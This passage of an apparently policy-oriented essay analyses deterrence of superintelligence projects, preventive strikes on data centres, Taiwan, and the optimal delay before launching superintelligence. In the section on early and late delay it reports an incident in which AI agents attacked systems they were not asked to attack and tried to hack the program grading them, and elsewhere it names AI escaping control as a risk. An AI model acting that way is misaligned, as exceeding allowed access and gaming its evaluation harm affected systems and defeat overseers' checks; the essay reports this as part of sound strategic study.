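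Delaney observes that a slower takeoff is easier to detect but less likely to produce a decisive advantage. MAIM therefore requires a takeoff slow enough for China to notice but fast enough to frighten it. Evidence for one of these conditions can be evidence against the other, so multiplying their separate probabilities, as Delaney does, gives only a rough answer.

Poor information is especially dangerous when a government fears missing a real threat much more than acting on a false alarm. Suppose an intelligence service examines many suspicious projects, of which 2 percent are real bids for dominance. It detects 90 percent of the real ones and raises false alarms over 5 percent of the others. About 73 percent of its alarms are then false. If the government thinks that domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack, and that an attack would work, it should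 still attack after every alarm, because the chance that the alarm is real is about 27 percent and any chance above 10 percent is enough to justify an attack.

Its rival can make the same calculation. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears being attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. The spiral could start with a mistaken report about a project that neither government had thought of as a bid for dominance.

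### Red lines and gradual progress

A red line is a stated threshold that is meant to trigger a response if someone crosses it. It works best when everyone can see whether that has happened. AI progress has few thresholds that clear, and the leader can use what Delaney calls "salami-slicing", adding a little computing power and automation at a time so that no single step seems worth a crisis.

METR's figures show how this could work. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 21 percent a month and about tenfold in a year. A rival that would certainly have objected to a sudden tenfold jump might not object to any single month's increase.

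Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous research is a usable red line, and that deterrence does not need an exact one. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the limit. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would cause a NATO member to shoot one down, but it is more cautious than it would be if NATO members never shot any down.

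In both examples, a state can easily avoid the act that risks a response. Russia can keep its aircraft at home, and no country needs to attack an American power grid. AI companies, by contrast, move closer to provoking a response by doing their ordinary work. A vague threat might make them somewhat more cautious, but they could not tell from it which of next month's experiments to cancel.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose making the line clearer over time through regular talks in which each government explains how it would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, small acts of sabotage could show where the line was. They compare this to laws that require "reasonable" behaviour without defining it. Under those laws, however, courts decide what is reasonable, and both parties have to accept the verdict. The United States and China have no such court, which weakens the comparison,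 because each would decide for itself whether the other's research had crossed the line.

### A false alarm at sea

A false alarm in 2026 nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that an intelligence report circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

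The claim came from a chatbot's mistake, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials examined the underlying evidence and stopped the operation.

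One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". This may exaggerate the danger, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The account rests on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026), and CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot was under direct human supervision. The human analyst still missed the error, although other people caught it later.

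The same mistake would be harder to catch under MAIM. Officials could check a specific claim about a ship's cargo against the original intelligence. A claim that a company had started fully autonomous research would involve much more judgment, and experts might disagree about it even with all the evidence. The Americans could also turn their aircraft around, whereas an attacker cannot take back malicious software once it has corrupted a rival's training run.

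### Coercion or self-defence

Rehman and colleagues object to MAIM partly on principle. They call the threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". The state making the threat decides alone what its rival may build, and threatens force to impose that decision. They also fear that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

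Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, and regard such sabotage as self-defence. They argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and might even be committing an act of war. Such dominance could remove the nuclear deterrent that other countries rely on for their survival, so in their view a rival that disabled the project would only be preserving the balance of power. They accept that few people see it this way today, but they expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

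The argument for threatening sabotage is convincing when a government openly tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, but less so for the projects that exist. American companies are building more capable AI to sell it, even if it also helps them design its successor. China might sincerely mistake this commercial work for a bid for dominance. Both governments could then believe that they were defending themselves, a security dilemma that can lead to war.

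Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. In their view, states would fear a rival's superintelligence, misread poor intelligence and consider early attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a policy of deterrence also requires governments to develop methods of sabotage, plan how to use them and keep the targets exposed. These preparations make it easier to order an attack in a crisis that might otherwise have passed without one.

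### Restraint instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead formally promise not to attack each other's AI, as part of a wider plan he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". Each country would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. It would also hide, disperse and protect its data centres and strengthen the rest of society against AI-enabled attacks. A rival would then have less reason to launch a sudden attack, because it could not expect to win with one.

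Mazarr's forecast differs from the one behind the plan. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields, so no country gains everything at once. He thinks the more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist's engineered virus, an attack on critical infrastructure or an AI that escapes control. Bombing the other country's data centres would do little about most of these, and the two governments could work together on some.

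In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience. Like Mazarr, they draw on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War. They want to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American technological progress.

The two approaches conflict over whether states should protect their data centres. Under MAIM, a well-defended data centre is a sign that its owner may be preparing a bid for dominance, whereas under Mazarr's plan it is a sign that nobody can gain by attacking. A state cannot follow both, and if two countries chose differently, the one that left its data centres exposed would have reason to fear the one that defended its own.

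A promise of restraint is also easiest to keep while progress is gradual. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead, its rival would have to either break the promise or trust the leader. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change perceptions, but doubts that one will appear. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully autonomous research could be such a threshold. The choice between threats and assurances therefore depends heavily on whether the last stage of AI research takes years or months.

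### What a working regime would do to the date

MAIM would delay superintelligence only if its red line covered how states develop AI. A red line against getting too far ahead of other states might not cause any delay, because the leader could comply by letting them catch up, for example by tolerating theft. They could then all reach superintelligence together, on the date the leader would have reached it anyway.

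A rule against fully autonomous research could delay superintelligence considerably. Suppose that once AI can do research on its own, it would need one year to reach superintelligence, while people working with AI would need four. If every state obeyed the rule, superintelligence would arrive three years later. The delay would be shorter if AI assistants kept making human researchers faster, because a company could automate nearly all of its research while leaving a few people in charge.

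Delaney gives a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, and possibly by much longer. Taken literally, Delaney's premises imply a 42 percent chance of a six-month delay (70 percent times 60 percent), because the second premise already includes that delay. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down afterwards. Neither figure includes the best outcome for deterrence, in which the United States slows down because of the threat and China never has to attack.

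The threat of sabotage could also make superintelligence arrive sooner. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to prevent the strike. A leading state that believed this would want to reach superintelligence as quickly and secretly as possible. Protecting its data centres would slow it down, unless it decided that speed was better protection.

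Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to be temporary. They hope it will hold back the most dangerous projects "for some years", until governments can rely on verification instead. They think the threat of sabotage would help bring about the move to verification, because states will not open their data centres to foreigners without a strong reason. The delay could then continue under an agreement, or end once both sides were satisfied that they could build superintelligence safely.

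MAIM could also end badly. If researchers found a way to train the most advanced AI with far fewer chips, or to spread the work over many small sites, rivals would no longer know what to watch or attack. A state could also protect its projects so well that rivals could no longer credibly threaten to sabotage them, or it could attempt a breakout, secretly racing past the limit before anyone could react. MAIM would still have delayed superintelligence by years, but a country that had used those years to prepare a breakout would be closer to superintelligence than its rivals knew.

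The regime might also come too late. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher in March 2028. It might fall short of the autonomous fleet that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, but it would be a large step towards one. From the end of 2026, governments that wanted to deter the final step would have little more than a year to agree on what that step was, learn to detect it and convince each other that they would respond.

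## Preventive attack: the time it buys and the war it risks

If the threat of sabotage fails to stop a rival's AI project, the government that made the threat must back down or attack. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that it uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Whether it makes sense depends on how long it would delay the rival and how likely it is to start a war between nuclear powers.

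### How much of an AI project would survive

An AI project consists mainly of chips, trained models and its researchers' knowledge. An attack on data centres destroys chips and may destroy models, but it leaves most of the knowledge.

The war with Iran gives some evidence of how long physical damage lasts. In early March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to another in Bahrain damaged it too (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). More strikes followed (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). At the end of April the sites still could not support customers' applications, and full recovery could take nearly half a year (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026).

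These sites provide general cloud computing. The largest AI data centres use chips that are in short supply, so replacing them could take longer. But a government that considered the project vital could take chips from other users.

If progress is proportional to computing power, the delay equals the share of chips lost multiplied by the time it takes to replace them. A project that loses 70 percent of its chips for six months falls about four months behind. If the government immediately replaces half of the lost chips with chips from other data centres, the delay shrinks to about two months.

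A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and its owner can keep copies elsewhere. If an attack destroys the original, the owner loses only the training done since the last copy. The copies have to be far enough away to survive the attack, however. The strikes on Amazon's data centres permanently destroyed some customers' data, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*. Destroying the original also does nothing about a copy that another state has stolen.

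Knowledge is the hardest part of an AI project to destroy. Researchers who have trained a model once know which methods worked and need not repeat the failed experiments. Their methods also keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a project that lost two-thirds of its chips could match its old results a year later with the chips it had left, though it would still be behind where it would have been without the attack.

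Wildeford and Delaney add that an attack might fail because the owner could rebuild, move training to other sites or spread it over many, and a military project could go underground. Delaney points out elsewhere that computing power for AI is still highly concentrated, and that protecting it would take time.

Sabotage could also cause delay without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with an American model, or claim that it had. The United States might then not trust the model with military work. Nobody can yet reliably prove that a large model contains no hidden flaw, so it is hard to say how long such doubts would last.

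### What attacks did to nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, and experts still disagree about how much time they bought.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs. Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. That programme used enriched uranium instead of plutonium and employed thousands of people. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the attack reply that Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons and that, with a working reactor, he might have had them when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

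Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the best-known case of sabotage by software. It probably broke about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Obama administration officials estimated that this set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, doubted in 2013 that it had caused much delay, because Iran replaced the broken machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

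Estimates of how long the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites set back its program differed just as widely. In an early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years, while the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran stopped cooperating with the agency's inspectors, who could no longer account for about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the United States began bombing Iran again.

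An AI project could recover from an attack faster or more slowly than these programmes. It should recover faster because a company can copy a model in hours, whereas uranium takes years to enrich. But it could be slowed by a shortage of chips, because AI developers depend on a few factories for their best ones, while Iran could make its own centrifuges. The delay from a large physical attack on AI is therefore very uncertain, but several months to two years, as in most of the Iranian estimates, is a reasonable guess.

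Even a short delay could affect the order in which countries reach superintelligence. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so a six-month setback to American developers would remove most of their lead.

Iraq's response also suggests a longer-term risk. The United States has no government project to build superintelligence, and an attack on its companies might lead it to start one.

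### Whether a nuclear-armed state would dare

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), analysed three ways the race for AGI could lead to preventive war and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four conditions that make leaders more likely to attack (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*): they expect a large shift in the balance of power, an attack would work, it would bring them few losses, and conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

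The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to build AGI to keep its advantage. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI might become help them prepare for it, but also give them a reason to attack.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a threat to attack would be credible, because the attacker would fear retaliation. The United States has not ruled out a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would probably be more provocative. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

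Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival could reach the opposite conclusion. If it expected superintelligence to end its independence, and thought it could destroy enough of the American project to remove the lead, it might gamble that the war would stay limited. The gamble is more tempting because the rival could use a cyberattack or a conventional strike, which seem less likely than a nuclear attack to bring nuclear retaliation.

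Both arguments depend on how well the attack would work. Suppose China's leaders think nuclear war would be twice as bad as permanent subordination, and see a 40 percent chance of subordination if they do nothing. An attack that cut this chance to 20 percent would be worth up to a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. If the Americans could rebuild within months, the attack might cut the chance only to 35 percent, and would be worth at most a 2.5 percent risk. Leaders who thought subordination was as bad as nuclear war would accept twice these risks.

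The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when China was close to its first nuclear test. President Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China a grave danger, and his officials studied sabotage and air strikes. In July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman ask whether the Soviet Union would help or at least stand aside, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 estimated that even a successful attack would put China's facilities out of action for perhaps four or five years, and concluded that Chinese bombs would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of attacking. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation, and China carried out the test a month later.

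American intelligence analysts had also wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. It used enriched uranium, so an attack on the sites that worried Washington most might have missed the source of the bomb's material. A government looking for the decisive AI project could similarly misidentify it.

In 1969, after China had acquired nuclear weapons, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The two countries had fought on their border that year, but the Soviet Union did not attack the sites. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but both superpowers decided against attacking a much weaker country's nuclear programme, and the United States would be a far more dangerous target than China was.

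The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the main evidence that leaders will run nuclear risks to prevent a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think either country might risk war if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion. In 1962, Kennedy had photographs of the missiles in Cuba, and he still chose a blockade and a secret bargain over the air strike some advisers wanted. A government that feared superintelligence would probably also look for an option short of an attack, and its evidence would be harder to interpret.

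In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney described missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale", but Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, describes attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the two countries had been at war for more than four years, so this is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to an attack in peacetime. The strikes do suggest that data centres have become ordinary targets in wartime.

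Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A leader with AGI would be attacking a weaker rival and would already know what the technology could do, whereas a follower would have to attack a stronger rival over something that had not happened yet. This finding suggests worrying about an American attack on China at least as much as a Chinese attack on the United States, which is the case that discussions of sabotage usually consider.

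### Why pressure to strike early grows

Israel bombed Osirak when it did partly because the reactor was about to start operating. After that, an attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Strategists call this a closing window, meaning that an attack will soon become impossible or have much worse consequences.

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses a 1995 theory by James Fearon to explain the risk of war. War destroys things that both sides value, so rational states should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. They may still fight if each has secret information about its strength, or if one of them cannot be trusted to keep to the settlement later.

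Suppose a follower has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today over something worth 100, and would suffer losses of 15 from the fighting. Fighting is worth 25 to the follower, so it would accept any lasting settlement worth more than that. Once the leader has superintelligence, the follower's chance of winning falls to 5 percent. Fighting would then leave the follower worse off than giving in, so the leader would no longer need to offer it anything. A follower that expects this may prefer to fight now, even though both sides would be better off with a lasting settlement.

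Nuclear weapons can prevent war even then. If the follower's losses from war would exceed 40, fighting is worse for it than getting nothing, and a nuclear war would certainly cause losses that large. The danger is greatest when the follower thinks it can keep the war limited.

How worried the follower should be depends on how likely a country that builds superintelligence alone is to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney puts the chance above 50 percent. A commenter who had studied the question put it below 10 percent and thought other countries would be just as sceptical.

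The window for an attack can also close because the target is improving its defences. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, urges policymakers to consider protecting data centres physically. Mazarr and the RAND paper on preventive attack both recommend dispersed and hardened sites. Once finished, these would make an attack less attractive. But if an attack would cause a year's delay now and only two months' once the new sites open, a frightened rival has a reason to attack before then. Building the defences early, while nobody expects superintelligence within months, would avoid much of this danger.

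A rival that waits learns more about whether the project is dangerous, but it may wait too long. Katzke and Futerman note that an attack has to come before superintelligence is finished, because afterwards it might be impossible. A faster takeoff therefore forces leaders to decide with less evidence.

The leading state could relieve some of the pressure on rivals to attack by promising not to use superintelligence to destroy them, though nobody could punish it for breaking the promise once it was overwhelmingly powerful. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that the state's leaders could also be replaced, or want different things once domination became possible.

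Patell and Guest think reassurance could still work, because rivals would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use it to threaten their survival. If China thought each of these had a 50 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, it would see a one-in-eight chance of the outcome it feared. A modest promise might then be enough to keep it from attacking. The promise would have to come from the US government, even though private companies build the AI. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

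### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims the island. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

China could slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan's chip exports, without attacking American territory. It would lose some chips too, but export controls already keep it from buying the best ones. The United States has more reason to defend Taiwan if it believes the chips made there will decide who leads in AI.

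Losing Taiwan's chips would have little effect on a project that was nearly finished, because data centres would keep the chips they had. If American developers' computing power would double every year with new chips but stay constant without them, a project that needed six more months of planned computing would take a little over seven months without new chips, and one that needed three more years would take about ten years. Better algorithms and chip factories elsewhere would shorten the longer delay. A blockade would therefore postpone superintelligence substantially only if it began years beforehand.

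China's opportunity to slow American AI this way also shrinks as the United States builds more chip factories at home and superintelligence gets closer. A government in Beijing that wanted Taiwan for other reasons might see this as an argument for moving sooner.

A war over Taiwan could also remove the main obstacle to attacking data centres. Delaney observes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting. Neither country would have to start a war over AI, because AI projects would be among the targets in a war that had started for another reason.

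### When an attack would postpone superintelligence

An attack on the leader delays the first superintelligence by the length of the setback or the lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose American companies are a year from superintelligence and Chinese companies are 19 months from it. If an attack sets every American project back by four months, superintelligence arrives four months late and the Americans still finish first. If it sets them back by a year, China finishes first, seven months after the original date. Any other setback longer than seven months would have the same result.

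Attacking a single company would achieve even less. Several American companies are close to the frontier, so another might build superintelligence only weeks after the attacked company would have.

The delay would be longer if China stopped its own project too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown, and that if it attacked while continuing to race, it would probably provoke escalation. Retaliation against Chinese data centres could delay both countries, and a nuclear war would probably delay superintelligence for much longer than any sabotage.

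An attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI would delay the second country to reach superintelligence but not the first, because the attacker would already have AGI and could keep improving it.

Fear of an attack can change when superintelligence arrives even if nobody attacks. Companies might spread their training over more sites, move some of it underground and tell outsiders less. If this wasted a fifth of their computing power, a project with a year to go would take 15 months. But Iraq put far more people and money into its nuclear programme once the programme had gone into hiding, and a government that took over a threatened AI project could give it chips that no company could get. Such a project might finish sooner despite the waste. It would probably also shut out independent evaluators such as METR, which would make it much harder for rival governments to tell whether it had slowed down.

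## How much delay is worth having

Restraint, sabotage and attack could all postpone superintelligence, but a longer delay is not always better. Delay gives researchers time to learn how to control AI, society time to build defences against its misuse, and the public a chance to decide what it wants. But people die waiting for cures that superintelligence might have found, everyone goes without the wealth it might have created, and a careful developer may lose its lead to a careless one.

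### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that safety research would reduce this to 0.2e^(−t/2) after t years. Suppose also that each year of waiting is as bad as one percentage point of risk. The best delay is the one that makes the total loss as small as possible:

0.2e^(−t/2) + 0.01t

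The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 7.9 percentage points, the fifth by 1.1, and the sixth by 0.6, which is less than the loss from waiting that year. The best delay is 2 ln 10, or about 4.6 years, which leaves a risk of 2 percent.

Now suppose less careful rivals keep working during the delay, and the danger that they finish first raises the loss from waiting to 5 points a year. The best delay falls to 2 ln 2, or about 1.4 years, and the remaining risk is 10 percent. Waiting 4.6 years would now be worse than launching at once, with a total loss of 25 points instead of 20.

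How long it makes sense to wait therefore depends on whether rivals wait too. If they agreed to slow down and the loss from each year of delay fell back to 1 point, the best delay would be more than three years longer, and the total loss would fall from about 17 points to 7.

Coordination matters even more if safety research is slow. If the risk fell only as e^(−t/10), the best delay would be about seven years if each year of waiting loses 1 point, but zero if it loses 5. Firms may also fail to coordinate when safety research is fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that expect each other to race may do so even if safety can advance almost as fast as capability.

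### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the best-known attempt to calculate the right delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it would also put people at risk.

The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence could cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. An immediate launch would raise life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

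People can also wait for a safer launch. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is:

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results for a range of assumptions, including these:

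| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is unnecessary if safety research is very fast, and hardly worth having if the research is very slow. The longest delays are worthwhile when research moves at a moderate pace and the initial risk is high.

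Some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people care 3 percent less about each later year than the one before. It drops to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, and rises again to 1.1 years if people are cautious about gambling with their lives as well.

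The formula also probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, but the actual figure is roughly one in 130, based on 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. The formula's rate is too high because it gives everyone the same chance of dying in any year, whereas most people die old. With the lower death rate, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that halves every year rises from 2.6 years to about 4.4.

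### Critics, and calls for a much longer delay

Most of the paper's critics object to counting only people alive today. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that many people care about future generations, a concern the calculation leaves out. He also thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a small risk of an AI apocalypse. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and the paper does not mention consent.

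A commenter on the online version argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider this way of counting the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who may live in later millennia. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

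Counting future people makes a catastrophe worse and so lengthens the best delay, but much less than proportionally, because each further year of waiting removes less risk than the last. In the worked example, with a loss of 1 point for each year of delay, treating a catastrophe as ten times as bad raises the best delay from 4.6 years to 9.2, and treating it as a thousand times as bad raises it to 18.4.

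In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Others want to wait much longer. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, propose a global ban with no end date. Dario Amodei is much more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take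 many years.

These positions differ more in their estimates of the risk, and of how fast safety research can reduce it, than in their reasoning. The AI Futures Project has used, as an example, a 75 percent risk of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. If that risk fell by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula would give a best delay of about 13 years. The group's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything is July 2027, so a 13-year delay from then would end in 2040. The person-affecting view can therefore also support a long delay if the danger is great enough.

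### Early and late delay

A month of delay may be worth much more shortly before launch than years earlier. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. Using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show some of the behaviour researchers need to understand.

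Bostrom builds this idea into a more detailed model. Before AGI exists, safety research might reduce the risk by 5 percent a year. Once researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work, he assumes the risk falls by 70 percent a year for almost four months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent a year again. On these numbers, the first four months of research with the finished system remove 30 percent of the risk, while four months of earlier research remove less than 2 percent. If the risk is 20 percent when AGI becomes available, the best pause is 1.3 years.

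Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In some versions of his model, it is best to speed up the earlier work. But the model's rates are his assumptions, and the argument depends on researchers being able to study the finished system safely. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. A more capable system could do serious damage before its developers decided whether to launch it.

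*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of running an AI system from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause stops only the danger of building, since the existing system keeps running. Later research may be more productive, but it cannot undo a disaster that has already happened. The best time to slow down is therefore late enough for researchers to have realistic systems to study, but before those systems are dangerous to run.

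That time may be hard to recognise. A pause that comes too early can also make a later one less likely, because people may decide that the first was pointless. Bostrom proposes letting safety test results determine the launch date, with a longer wait if a system keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to accept the results.

### The overhang objection

A common objection to any pause is that chips and ideas would accumulate during it, so progress would jump when it ended. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang.

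Suppose the last stage before superintelligence would take 18 months at full speed, companies' computing power quadruples every year, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If the companies stop research for a year but keep buying chips, they will have four times as much computing power when they start again. The last stage then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause delays superintelligence by only about five months. Society also has less time to adjust to each advance.

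Algorithmic improvements can also accumulate during a delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, and that better algorithms triple what developers can do with a given amount of computing each year. If a ban on large training runs left both trends unchanged, the same budget would go about 15 times as far after two years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations would have been possible under various limits on computing power, and concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

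The objection is strongest against a pause that stops training but allows everything else and then ends suddenly. Gan's model shows how to avoid the jump. If computing power quadruples during a year's pause, a company can follow its original schedule, one year late, with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. This gives the full 12 months of delay, but the limit on capability research has to stay in place after the pause.

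A long pause might also slow the growth in computing power, because investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres. An overhang does not by itself make superintelligence arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. In the example, superintelligence arrives five months later, which gives researchers five more months to work on safety.

The more serious danger is that a long pause makes it easier for someone else to build superintelligence. Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until ordinary consumer hardware is powerful enough to build it, after which no government could control who does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a joint pause. After two years in which both sides comply, the follower could catch up in less than six months. Each extra year of delay may therefore be harder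 to enforce than the last.

### Nominal and effective delay

The overhang example shows why nominal delay should be distinguished from effective delay. Nominal delay is how long a company postpones an activity, such as a training run. Effective delay is how much later dangerous capabilities arrive as a result, and it can be much shorter.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a model. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median effective delay of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the nominal delay. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

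The forecasters simulate recursive self-improvement and compare when AI reaches given levels of ability with and without the delay. Because the inputs are uncertain, they repeat the comparison under a wide range of assumptions and report the median difference. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can still use existing models to test ideas during the six weeks, and the new model can benefit from what they learn.

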